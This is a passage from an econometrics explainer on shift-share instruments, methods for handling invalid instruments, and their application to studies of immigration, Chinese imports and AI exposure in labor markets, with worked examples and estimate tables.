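| Median, weighted median | Valid instruments are a majority, by number or by weight | At least five or so separate instruments | Useful as a rough check, but programs that copy one another can form a false majority |
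| Adaptive Lasso | Majority valid | Firm-level data and a large sample | Can handle correlated instruments; likely to miss small direct effects |
| Hard thresholding, confidence interval method, clustering | Largest group valid | Many strong instruments and a large sample | Best when programs differ in design; may discard valid programs that reach unusual firms |
| Mode | Largest group valid | Dozens of instruments | Poor, because with few instruments the result depends heavily on the bandwidth |
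| MR-Egger | Direct effects unrelated to strength | Many instruments of varied strength | Poor, because digital maturity links strength to direct effects |
| Bias-corrected or jackknife two-stage least squares | Direct effects unrelated to strength | Dozens or hundreds of instruments | Good for randomly assigned advisers or judges; poor for a handful of programs |
| MR-RAPS | Direct effects center on zero, with few outliers | Many instruments, preferably with separate samples for selection and estimation | Poor for government programs, whose side effects are mostly positive |
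| MR-PRESSO | Direct effects unrelated to strength, and fewer than half of instruments invalid | Many instruments | Poor, because it can remove valid programs |
| MR-GENIUS | Hidden causes do not change how firms respond to the instrument | One instrument that changes the variance of adoption | Possible for automatic product rollouts; poor if well-run firms respond more |
| Curvature | Direct effects have a simpler shape than the first stage | One instrument with several levels and a large sample | Possible for graded subsidies, but other investments have thresholds too |
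| Interactions | A stated minimum of valid instruments | Independent instruments that reinforce one another | Good for two separate lotteries, which are rare |
| Union interval | A stated minimum of valid instruments | Up to about 20 instruments | Suits the small number of instruments; often too wide to be useful |
| Searching and sampling intervals | Majority or largest group valid, by a margin that allows for noise | Several strong instruments and the correlations between their estimates | The best choice after selecting instruments; no protection against a shared flaw |

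## Shift-share instruments and the first use of these estimators on labor markets

Most of the estimators from genetics need many instruments, and a researcher studying AI may have only three. But labor economists often use a single instrument that contains dozens or hundreds of smaller ones. This shift-share instrument combines national shocks with each region's exposure to them. It is also called a Bartik instrument, after Timothy Bartik, who used one in a 1991 study of local wages and employment. According to Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, about one in eight instruments in National Bureau of Economic Research working papers is explicitly a shift-share.

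### How the instrument is built

Suppose that only two industries adopted AI between 2020 and 2025. (The numbers are invented.) Across the country, the share of workers using AI rose by 20 percentage points in finance and by 40 in software. To build the instrument for a region, a researcher multiplies each national increase by the share of the region's workers that the industry employed before 2020, and adds the results. In general, with shocks g and shares s,

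z = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … 

If finance and software each employed 10% of a region's workers, and adoption then rose nationally by 20 points in finance and 40 points in software, the region's instrument is 0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 40 = 6 points. The region's actual adoption might reflect a local boom that also raises wages, but the national increases and old employment shares are less likely to reflect one.

Suppose also that AI adoption in each of four regions rises by exactly the amount the instrument predicts, and that the true effect of AI on wages is 0.20, so 10 percentage points of adoption raise wages by 2%. Software companies also hired heavily for reasons unrelated to AI, which raised a region's wages by 0.8% for every 10% of its workers in software.

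| Region | Finance share | Software share | Instrument (points of AI adoption) | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 10% | 6 | 2.0% |
| East | 30% | 10% | 10 | 2.8% |
| South | 10% | 30% | 14 | 5.2% |
| West | 30% | 30% | 18 | 6.0% |

Regressing wage growth on adoption with the shift-share instrument gives an estimate of 0.36, almost twice the true effect. With only one instrument, the researcher has no second estimate to compare it with.

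Each share is also a candidate instrument. East and North have the same software share, but East has 4 points more adoption and 0.8 points more wage growth, so the finance share gives a ratio estimate of 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.20. South and North differ only in their software share, and the gaps are 8 points in adoption and 3.2 points in wage growth, so the software share gives 3.2 ÷ 8 = 0.40. The software share is invalid because of the hiring spree, and the 0.36 is a weighted average of the two ratios. A study with 19 shares likewise relies on 19 exclusion restrictions, even if it defends only one.

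### Valid shares or random shocks

Write ε for everything other than AI that affects a region's wage growth. The instrument is valid if it is uncorrelated with ε. The shocks are the same for every region, so the covariance splits by industry, as Park (2025), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, shows for two shocks:

cov(z, ε) = g₁ × cov(s₁, ε) + g₂ × cov(s₂, ε)

There are two ways to argue that this sum is zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments*, assume that each covariance is zero, so every share is a valid instrument and the shocks can take any value without biasing the estimate. In the example, this means that without AI, wages would have grown at the same rate in regions with many finance workers as in regions with few, and likewise for software workers. The assumption fails for software workers because of the hiring spree.

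Borusyak and colleagues argue that this assumption is most plausible when the shares are "tailored" to the question. The share of a city's population that came from Cuba mostly measures the city's exposure to Cuban migration. Employment shares are "generic", because a region with many software workers is exposed to everything that happens to software. They point out that two well-known studies, one of Chinese imports and one of industrial robots, use essentially the same employment shares as instruments. Gallen and Raymond found the same problem with terrain, and it applies to AI as well.

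The other argument, from Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel's *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018), allows every share to be invalid, provided the shocks are as good as random. The covariances in the formula are then nonzero but unrelated to the size of the shocks, so the terms cancel out when there are many industries.

The errors do not cancel when there are only two industries. Suppose a lottery had decided whether finance or software got the larger shock. Regions with more workers in the two industries combined would get a higher instrument value either way, so the researcher must control for the combined share. Here, that means comparing East with South, which both have a combined share of 40%. Because software got the larger shock, South has 4 points more adoption than East. Its wages also grew 2.4 points more, which gives an estimate of 0.60. If finance had got the larger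 shock, East would have had 4 points more adoption, but South's wages would still have grown 0.8 points more, for an estimate of −0.20. The two estimates average 0.20, the true effect, but each is off by 0.40. With several hundred industries, most of these errors cancel within a single lottery.

Borusyak and colleagues also prove that the shift-share estimate is identical to one from a regression in which the industries are the observations and the shocks are the instrument. Each industry's outcome is average wage growth across regions, weighted by how much each region depends on that industry. A study of 722 regions and ten industries therefore has only ten shocks, and effectively fewer if two or three of them dominate. Regions with similar industries also have similar errors, so ordinary standard errors can be too small. The industry-level regression corrects for this.

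This result resembles that of Kolesár and colleagues, whose estimator works with invalid instruments if their direct effects are unrelated to their strength. Here the shares are the invalid instruments, and their direct effects must be unrelated to the shocks. This condition is easier to defend when researchers know how the shocks arose. It would hold if a government assigned subsidies to industries by lottery, but probably not for national AI adoption by industry, because industries adopt AI for reasons that also affect their hiring.

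Researchers often don't make clear which of the two arguments they are making. Park reviewed the use of these instruments in political science and found that only about half of the articles published since 2021 cite either one. Many of those state the assumption without defending or testing it.

### Rotemberg weights

If the shares are the source of validity, it matters which ones influence the estimate most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the shift-share estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the individual shares, using what they call Rotemberg weights. A share's weight is proportional to its shock times the share's covariance with adoption. In the example, both shares vary equally between regions, so the weights are proportional to 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 for finance and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for software. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the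 weighted average is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.36.

In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published a study of how Chinese imports affected American manufacturing jobs, using an instrument that combines 397 industry shares with the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, in their *Online Appendix for Bartik Instruments* (2020), find that five industries carry half of the total weight: computers, games and toys, audio and video equipment, telephone apparatus, and computer peripherals. The 2013 study emphasized low-skill, labor-intensive goods, but four of these five are high-skill industries in which new technology may have cut jobs regardless of China. The size of the import shock explains less than a fifth of the variation in the weights, so a researcher could not have guessed them from the trade data.

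A share's weight measures how much the combined estimate would be biased if the share were invalid, but it doesn't show whether the share is invalid. Software's weight in the example would still be 0.8 without the hiring spree. An invalid share with a low weight can still cause a large bias. If the finance share's ratio estimate were wrong by 1.0, it would move the combined estimate by 0.20, more than the 0.16 that software adds now. Some weights can also be negative, and a share with a negative weight that overstates the effect pulls the combined estimate down.

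When a share has a high weight, researchers often drop it and check whether the result changes. This check only makes sense if some shares may be invalid while others are valid, which is the situation the estimators from genetics address.

### Apfel's procedure

Apfel (2019), in *Relaxing the Exclusion Restriction in Shift-Share Instrumental Variable Estimation*, applied two of those estimators to shift-share studies. The procedure has four steps:

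1. List the shares that are plausibly valid on economic grounds.
2. Treat each as a separate instrument, and use the adaptive Lasso (if most shares are valid) or the confidence interval method (if the valid ones form the largest group) to find the invalid ones.
3. Add the rejected shares to the regression as control variables.
4. Estimate the effect again with the accepted shares. This can be done with a shift-share instrument built only from them, or with each one as a separate instrument in two-stage least squares or LIML, which is less biased when instruments are weak.

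Suppose insurance and legal services had also adopted AI in the example, and their shares gave ratio estimates of 0.20, the same as finance. Three of the four estimates would then match, and both methods would reject the software share as invalid in a large enough sample. With software as a control, the researcher compares only regions with equal software shares, and the estimate is 0.20. Dropping software from the instrument without controlling for it would still leave the estimate biased if finance and software companies clustered in the same cities.

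Apfel explains why some shares may be invalid and others valid with the example of immigration. The usual instrument for immigration combines the share of each region's population that came from each country decades ago with recent national inflows from that country, because new immigrants tend to settle near earlier ones. The direct effect of country j's share is

πⱼ = αⱼ + ρφⱼ

Here αⱼ is any lasting effect of the early settlers on today's wages, φⱼ measures how far they chose places with unusual economic conditions, and ρ is how much of those conditions persists. A share is valid if αⱼ is zero and either φⱼ or ρ is zero. Wages probably mattered less to people who came to join relatives than to people who came on work visas, so φⱼ should differ between countries. This is a good argument that some shares are valid, but it does not show that the valid shares are a majority or the largest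 group.

### Immigration and wages

The first application uses data that the economists Gaetano Basso and Giovanni Peri assembled on 722 American commuting zones (groups of counties within which most people live and work) over three decades. The instruments are the 1970 population shares of 19 origin groups, such as Mexico, the Philippines, and the United Kingdom and Ireland. With all 19 shares as separate instruments, two-stage least squares gives an estimated increase of about 0.52% in high-skilled workers' wages for each one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of employment.

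Both selection methods remove shares until the rest pass a test of whether they agree. With the standard test, a version of the Sargan test, and the recommended cutoff of about 0.013, Apfel's procedure rejected no shares for any group of workers. Raising the cutoff to 0.05 or 0.10 made no difference for high-skilled workers or for workers as a whole. For low-skilled workers, the confidence interval method rejected one share at 0.05 and four at 0.10.

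The standard test can be unreliable with weak instruments, so Apfel repeated the selection with the Anderson–Rubin test, which remains reliable in that case. It checks whether the shares still predict wages once the researcher subtracts an assumed effect of immigration. With this test, the two methods rejected between 9 and 15 of the 19 shares.

| Workers | Estimator | All 19 shares | Adaptive Lasso, Anderson–Rubin test | Confidence interval method, Anderson–Rubin test |
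|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Shift-share | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| All | Two-stage least squares | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| High-skilled | Shift-share | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| High-skilled | Two-stage least squares | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.53 |
| Low-skilled | Shift-share | −0.66 | −0.72 | −0.15 |
| Low-skilled | Two-stage least squares | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.50 |

Apfel prefers the last column because the adaptive Lasso needs a valid majority, and the methods often rejected more than half of the shares. In the main result, the effect on high-skilled wages changes from 0.52 to −0.53, with a standard error of 0.17. Apfel concludes that the standard estimate has a strong upward bias, as most researchers in this field would expect if immigrants move to places where wages are rising anyway.

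Some details support this reading. Central and Eastern Europe appears on almost every list of rejected shares, and many emigrants from there chose coastal cities that stayed prosperous for decades. The methods also rejected the share for the Philippines. In an earlier study of immigration and relative wages in American cities, the Philippines had the largest Rotemberg weight among college-educated workers. Borusyak and colleagues note that its share in that study was already correlated with the wage gap between natives and immigrants before the study period.

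But for high-skilled workers, the shift-share instrument built from the same accepted shares gives 0.27, while two-stage least squares gives −0.53. The two estimators weight the shares differently because only the first uses the national inflows. If the ten accepted shares were valid and all measured one effect, the weights would matter little. The gap of 0.80 is large next to standard errors of 0.29 and 0.17, so the accepted group probably still mixes different effects or contains invalid shares. The standard error of 0.17 is also too small, because it is calculated as if the selected group were known in advance.

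The two methods also differed in which shares they rejected. For high-skilled workers, the adaptive Lasso rejected eleven and the confidence interval method nine, with five in common, about as many as two random lists of those lengths would share. For all workers the overlap was four, slightly less than chance would produce. Apfel finds the overlap between the lists reassuring. It is large when the same method is applied to different groups of workers, but those runs use the same shares and similar wages, so they would tend to produce similar lists even if the method were picking the wrong countries.

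The confidence interval method failed differently on the low-skilled results. It rejected 15 of the 19 shares, including Mexico's, and kept the other four, which were for the United Kingdom and Ireland, Vietnam, Oceania, and the rest of the Americas. The first-stage F-statistic fell from 171 to 0.65, so the remaining shares barely predict where immigrants went. The two-stage least squares estimate is −0.50 with a standard error of 0.70, and the LIML estimate is −4.1 with a standard error of 18.8. The method tends to keep weak instruments like these four.

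### Recent and earlier immigration

Jaeger, Ruist and Stuhler raise another objection to this instrument in *Shift-Share Instruments and the Impact of Immigration*. If immigrants from the same countries keep moving to the same places, the instrument is correlated with the local economy's continuing response to earlier arrivals, such as investment by firms and moves by other workers. The estimate then mixes the short-run and long-run effects of immigration.

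Apfel therefore also estimated the effects of current and earlier immigration together, using 19 shares from 1970 and 19 from 1980. Before selection, the estimates were positive for current immigration and negative for earlier immigration, the reverse of what Jaeger and colleagues expect. After selection with an adaptive Lasso for two treatments and the Anderson–Rubin test, both estimates had the expected signs. Most of the rejected shares were from 1980, which makes sense because conditions in 1980 were more likely to persist into the study period and because more immigrants had work visas by then.

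This is probably the best result in the reanalysis, but it is borderline. With two treatments and 38 shares, the method needs at least 28 valid shares. It rejected between nine and eleven, which leaves 27 to 29.

### Chinese imports

The second application returns to the study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with the same 722 commuting zones over two periods. The original study estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced manufacturing employment by 0.60 percentage points. Apfel treated the 397 industry shares as separate instruments.

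| Selection | Shares rejected | Shift-share | Two-stage least squares | LIML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.60 | −0.18 | −2.74 |
| Adaptive Lasso, standard test, 0.05 cutoff | 1 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −1.03 |
| Confidence interval method, standard test, 0.05 cutoff | 8 | −0.69 | −0.17 | −7.50 |
| Adaptive Lasso, Anderson–Rubin test | 63 | −0.72 | −0.44 | −0.93 |
| Confidence interval method, Anderson–Rubin test | 128 | −0.92 | 0.12 | 2.02 |

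With the standard test and its recommended cutoff, neither method rejected any share. Apfel describes the results as relatively robust, which is fair for the shift-share estimates. They are all negative, and even the interval around −0.92 (about −1.27 to −0.58) includes the original estimate.

The estimates in the other two columns are much less stable. Two-stage least squares with 397 instruments is biased toward the ordinary regression estimate, which is −0.17 in the replication by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, so the two-stage estimate of −0.18 is not good evidence against the original result. But the same estimator gives a positive effect after the confidence interval method removes 128 shares. Most of the LIML estimates are too imprecise to use, including the original estimate of −2.74, which has a standard error of 75.

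Apfel also compares the rejected industries with those that Autor and colleagues had worried about. Up to 29% of the rejected industries make computers, electronics or other machinery, up to 16% are linked to construction, and up to 16% make clothing, shoes or textiles. These groups cover eight of the 20 broad classes of manufacturing, so many of the rejected industries would fall into them by chance. Electronic computers, the industry with the largest Rotemberg weight, was not among the rejected industries.

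Generic shares are hard to defend here, since industries that compete with China may also be losing jobs to automation. The shock argument is more promising, because there are hundreds of industries, and Borusyak and colleagues found that the import shocks were unrelated to industry characteristics such as skill levels and earlier investment in computers. Apfel also tried this version, using industries as the observations and the import growth of eight other rich countries as separate instruments. Neither test rejected any of the instruments. Two-stage least squares and LIML both give about −0.24, less than half the original effect.

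That agreement is better evidence than anything in the table, but the eight instruments could share a flaw. If demand for a product fell throughout the rich world, imports from China would fall in all eight countries, and so would American jobs. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also note that the shock-based estimate shrinks to a sixth of its size and loses statistical significance when researchers compare industries only within the same broad class.

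### Why the choice of test matters so much

Both selection methods remove shares only when the test finds disagreement, so a test with little power leaves invalid shares in place. Apfel notes that the standard test loses power when there are many instruments, and this seems to have happened with the import data. In their replication with the same industry shares, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ran three versions of a test for agreement, and all three overwhelmingly rejected it. Their estimates also ranged from −0.21 to −1.94 depending on how they combined the shares, which they read as a sign of misspecification. The bias-corrected estimator of Kolesár and colleagues gave −0.29, far from LIML's −1.94, though the LIML estimate is very noisy. An estimator designed for many weak instruments gave −1.13 with a standard error of 0.04. So the fact that the standard procedure rejected no shares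 is very weak evidence that they were valid.

The Anderson–Rubin results have the opposite problem. If a few shares had large direct effects and the rest had none, the two tests should have rejected roughly the same shares. Instead, one rejected none and the other rejected half, which suggests that the estimates are spread out, with no clear gap between valid and invalid shares. In that case, the method keeps whichever shares happen to have similar estimates, and a small change in the cutoff or the method can change the answer.

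Effects that differ between shares could produce the same spread even if every share were valid. Immigrants from Mexico and India have different skills on average and compete with different workers, so there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect on wages. Apfel suggests running the methods separately on groups of shares where a constant effect is plausible. This is feasible with 397 industries, but dividing 19 origin groups by skill would leave only a handful of shares in each skill group.

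We therefore would not treat −0.53 as a better estimate of the effect of immigration on high-skilled wages than 0.52. But the reanalysis does give a good reason to distrust the 0.52. If most of the 19 shares were valid, two methods that work under that assumption should give similar estimates, but they give 0.18 and −0.53. Apfel recommends the methods as a robustness check and says that a convincing argument for the shares is still "imperative", partly because all of the shares could be invalid in similar ways.

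## Studies that compare occupations and regions by AI exposure

Most labor market data do not show who uses AI, so economists rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. The most widely used scoring rules, which Eloundou and others published in 2024, count a task as exposed if generative AI could at least halve the time it takes. Scores are high for software developers and low for janitors.

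If researchers also know how many people in each occupation use AI, they can treat exposure as an instrument and calculate a ratio estimate. Without adoption data, they can report only the reduced form, βγ + π.

If exposure affected jobs only through AI, the reduced form would have the right sign, and a value of zero would mean that AI had no effect. Its size would be hard to interpret without knowing how much adoption differed. For example, if employment fell by 18 percentage points more in exposed occupations, the ratio estimate would be −0.45 if adoption there was 40 points higher, but −0.90 if it was 20 points higher.

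Both kinds of study need the exclusion restriction, which here means that exposed occupations would have done as well as the others if AI had not arrived. Most exposed occupations are desk jobs, and many things besides AI have affected desk jobs since 2020.

### Tasks in 35 European countries

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses data on both exposure and adoption from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which covers about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Interviewers asked whether people used AI such as ChatGPT at work, and 12% said they did. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. It was 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations and nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

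In the same survey, AI users were 13 points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may be more likely to take up AI.

To deal with this, Henseke keeps only people who use a computer at work and groups them into 344 cells, one for each combination of country and broad occupation. The instrument for a cell is its occupation's exposure score times the country's average adoption rate, calculated without that cell. Controls for occupation and country remove anything that affects an occupation equally across Europe, or all of a country's occupations equally. The estimate therefore depends on whether exposed occupations changed more in countries where AI use is common. The estimate is valid if nothing except AI would have caused this difference.

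| Estimate (standard error) | Technology removed tasks | Technology created tasks | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, no controls | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.65 (0.06) | |
| Ordinary regression, occupation and country controls | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.21 (0.10) | |
| Instrument | −0.25 (0.13) | 0.10 (0.16) | 43.2 |
| Instrument, also controlling for home working | −0.48 (0.28) | −0.01 (0.28) | 18.7 |
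| Instrument based on AI use reported by firms | −0.24 (0.13) | 0.07 (0.23) | 32.5 |

An estimate of 0.10 means that the share of workers reporting new tasks would be 10 points higher if everyone in a cell used AI than if nobody did. None of the instrument estimates is significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Henseke concludes that early adoption had no detectable effect on tasks, and notes that this fits Danish records, which show no effect on earnings or hours. A moderate effect could easily have gone undetected, though, because the 95% interval for new tasks runs from about −0.22 to 0.42, which includes the 10-point gap between users and non-users.

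The home working control matters most for judging the instrument. When Henseke adds the share of each cell that works from home at least sometimes, the first-stage F-statistic falls from 43.2 to 18.7, so part of the instrument's power to predict AI use came from its link to home working. Henseke accepts that the instrument partly captures general digitalization as well as AI. Controlling for home working removes one such channel, but new accounting software or online customer portals could still change office work in the same countries. The weaker first stage also tends to magnify the bias from any remaining direct effect of the instrument on the outcome.

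Henseke argues that any remaining bias would push the estimates upward, since digitalization also removes and creates tasks. This is plausible for new tasks but harder to accept for removed tasks. The estimate for removed tasks is −0.25, and it falls to −0.48 with the control for home working. Taken literally, these estimates mean that AI makes workers much less likely to say that technology has taken over some of their tasks. The negative estimates may be due to chance, but the instrument could also have a negative direct effect. Offices in the countries that use AI most may have digitized years earlier, leaving fewer tasks for technology to remove by 2024.

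### Comparing regions and countries

Exposure scores can also rank regions. A region's AI exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by each occupation's share of the region's employment in an earlier year. This is a shift-share measure with the scores as the shocks. It is hard to argue that these shocks are as good as random, because the scoring rules give office work higher scores. Researchers instead have to argue that the shares are valid, meaning that, without AI, regions with many office workers would have developed like other regions.

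Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a design for comparing regions by AI exposure. They measure exposure to AI separately from exposure to the automation of routine work, which is useful because AI exposure is higher in cities and automation exposure is higher in rural areas. But their panel of 120 regions is an illustrative calibration, so their estimates, including higher wages where AI exposure is higher, are not evidence about real regions.

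*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) studies 24 to 27 European countries between 2018 and 2025, measuring AI activity with a published index of how fast hiring of people with AI skills grows relative to all hiring. Employment growth was about 0.5 percentage points lower where the index was one standard deviation higher. Most of this apparent displacement comes from two or three countries. The smallest effect that the panel running to 2025 could reliably detect is 1.8 to 4.5 times the size of the estimate, and in that panel the association disappears without 2021, when the employment survey changed.

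Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. The index rises when firms hire more AI specialists, but it also rises when they cut other hiring, which lowers employment growth with or without AI. Bertamini and colleagues prove that the coefficient can take either sign when AI has no effect on jobs. Country and year controls don't help, because each one adds an unknown along with an equation, just as each extra instrument does in the general problem of invalid instruments. A valid instrument for AI hiring would solve the problem, but the researchers found none. The most likely candidates, venture capital and the migration of people with AI skills, both rise when the economy is doing well and could affect employment in other ways.

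### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026, revised August 2026) provides the best-known reduced-form evidence. This Stanford study uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

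Older workers show no comparable gap, and the study finds no sign of job losses across the economy. Companies mostly hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, and separations did not rise. Base pay changed little.

The study has no first stage because ADP's data do not identify the firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match them to records of AI adoption. They instead grouped states by how much their workers use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and it fell least in the states that use it least. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but high-use states may also differ in other ways, such as how many people work remotely.

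The more detailed analysis compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, controlling for other features of each occupation. It uses only firms that were in the data for the whole period from 2018 to 2026.

| Controls | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
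| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The 95% interval for the last row is about −19 to 3 points, which includes both zero and the original estimate. Controlling for college degrees changes the estimate most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations. If generative AI is best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, a high share of graduates is part of what makes an occupation exposed, and the control removes some of AI's real effect. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better one. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, partly because few occupations allow a direct comparison. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates.

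Employment trends before ChatGPT cast doubt on exposure as an instrument. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. Hardly anyone used generative AI at work then, so exposure's first stage was close to zero and the whole rise must be a direct effect of exposure. This probably happened because the pandemic spared desk jobs.

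The gap then narrowed, returning to its earlier level by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the end of a pandemic boom had caused the decline, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against that particular explanation. But the exclusion restriction requires the direct effect to have been zero since 2022, and it was clearly not zero in the preceding years.

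If demand had weakened for the work that exposed occupations do, older, more experienced workers should have lost out too. Their stability makes a general downturn in office work unlikely, but it does not rule out a change that mainly affects beginners.

The type of AI use also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude conversations to measure how often people in each occupation delegate tasks to the chatbot and how often they work through tasks with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, each additional standard deviation of delegation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth, while working through tasks with the chatbot had no significant association. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is a cause.

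The size of the gap in the payroll data may not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health care and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference.

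Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, find a similar decline in another government survey, the Current Population Survey, with data up to June 2026. They scored each occupation on what AI could do before chatbots, and again with chatbots, reasoning models and agents. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation rise in an occupation's score. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such decline. The losses were mostly among young people without degrees who worked in office and customer service jobs, and the technical occupations where AI advanced most contributed little.

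### Interest rates, technology hiring and remote work

When the first version of the Stanford study appeared in August 2025, critics offered other explanations for its findings. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology companies or remote work.

Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, since American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the payroll estimate hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for sensitivity to interest rates, and the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The control is imperfect because it is based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it might miss a technology company that stopped hiring when borrowing became expensive. Timing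 is a stronger argument against this explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

The technology sector expanded quickly during the pandemic and began to contract in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. This probably does not explain the decline, because the payroll estimate is essentially the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. The small contribution of technical occupations in Dominski and colleagues' data also counts against this explanation.

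Remote work is a more serious rival explanation because it could especially affect beginners. New hires learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder from home, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which concludes that remote work is the main reason for higher unemployment among recent graduates. Temple University (2026) describes research by its economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm from AI exposure.

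In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) make the most detailed case for remote work, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Across 683 occupations, AI exposure and the share of job ads that offer remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77, so a study that measures only one will pick up much of the other.

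Their firm-level analysis is a shift-share design in which a firm's exposure is the average of occupation scores, weighted by its hiring between 2017 and 2019. When each exposure is tested separately, one standard deviation more AI exposure lowers the junior share of new hires by 1.59 percentage points after 2022, and one standard deviation more remote work exposure lowers it by 1.88. When the regression includes both, the effect of remote work is still 1.57 points, but the effect of AI shrinks to 0.45. A separate analysis of occupations within states is similar, with AI's effect falling from 1.34 to 0.41 points. For the share of job ads open to people with little experience, AI's estimated effect changes sign.

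The timing also fits remote work better than AI. According to the essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires had already fallen about 5 percentage points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

Other data are less favorable to this explanation. In the payroll study, controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied the Lambert and Schindler analysis as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement to Lambert and Schindler's use of online résumés and job ads. Dominski and colleagues find that controlling for how much remote work changed in each occupation makes almost no difference, but that also controlling for its level removes up to half of the decline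 among young workers.

The comparison may also understate the effect of AI, because Lambert and Schindler measure remote work by what employers offered in job ads in 2021 and 2022, but AI by what the technology could do. When two related causes are in the same regression, the one measured less accurately tends to lose some of its estimated effect to the other. They simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result.

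Another complication is that remote work seems to increase AI adoption. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, estimates that a 10-point rise in the share of remote jobs that a firm advertised in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its ads mentioning generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 percentage points. Across occupations within the same firm, the increase was 0.7 points. Schubert's instrument is how much a firm competes for workers with other firms likely to offer remote work. A second instrument, long commutes in the places where the firm hired before the pandemic, gives similar results. The explanation is that remote work forces firms to invest in digital systems and hire technical staff, both of which make AI easier to adopt.

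Schubert's instrument may be imperfect, since rivals that offer remote work may also push a firm to adopt AI. But if the result is right, remote work affects both AI adoption and the hiring of beginners, so a study that ignores it will count some of the harm from remote work as harm from AI. Controlling for remote work can create the opposite error. If remote work led firms to adopt AI, and AI then replaced junior staff, Lambert and Schindler's regression could attribute those losses to remote work. Their estimate of 1.57 points for remote work may therefore include some of AI's effect, which would make their estimate of 0.45 for AI too low.

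### Several exposure indices as several instruments

Researchers have built many exposure indices, and one could treat each as a separate instrument and use the estimators from genetics to discard the invalid ones. Suppose programs 1 to 4 in the earlier table are still valid instruments, but rows 5 to 9 are now five exposure indices. The direct effect then has to change from 0.02 to 0.06 in row 8 and from 0.08 to 0.03 in row 9.

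| Instrument | First stage (γ) | Direct effect (π) | Reduced form (Γ) | Ratio estimate (Γ/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (programs) | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.020 to 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 5 (index) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 6 (index) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 7 (index) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| 8 (index) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 9 (index) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

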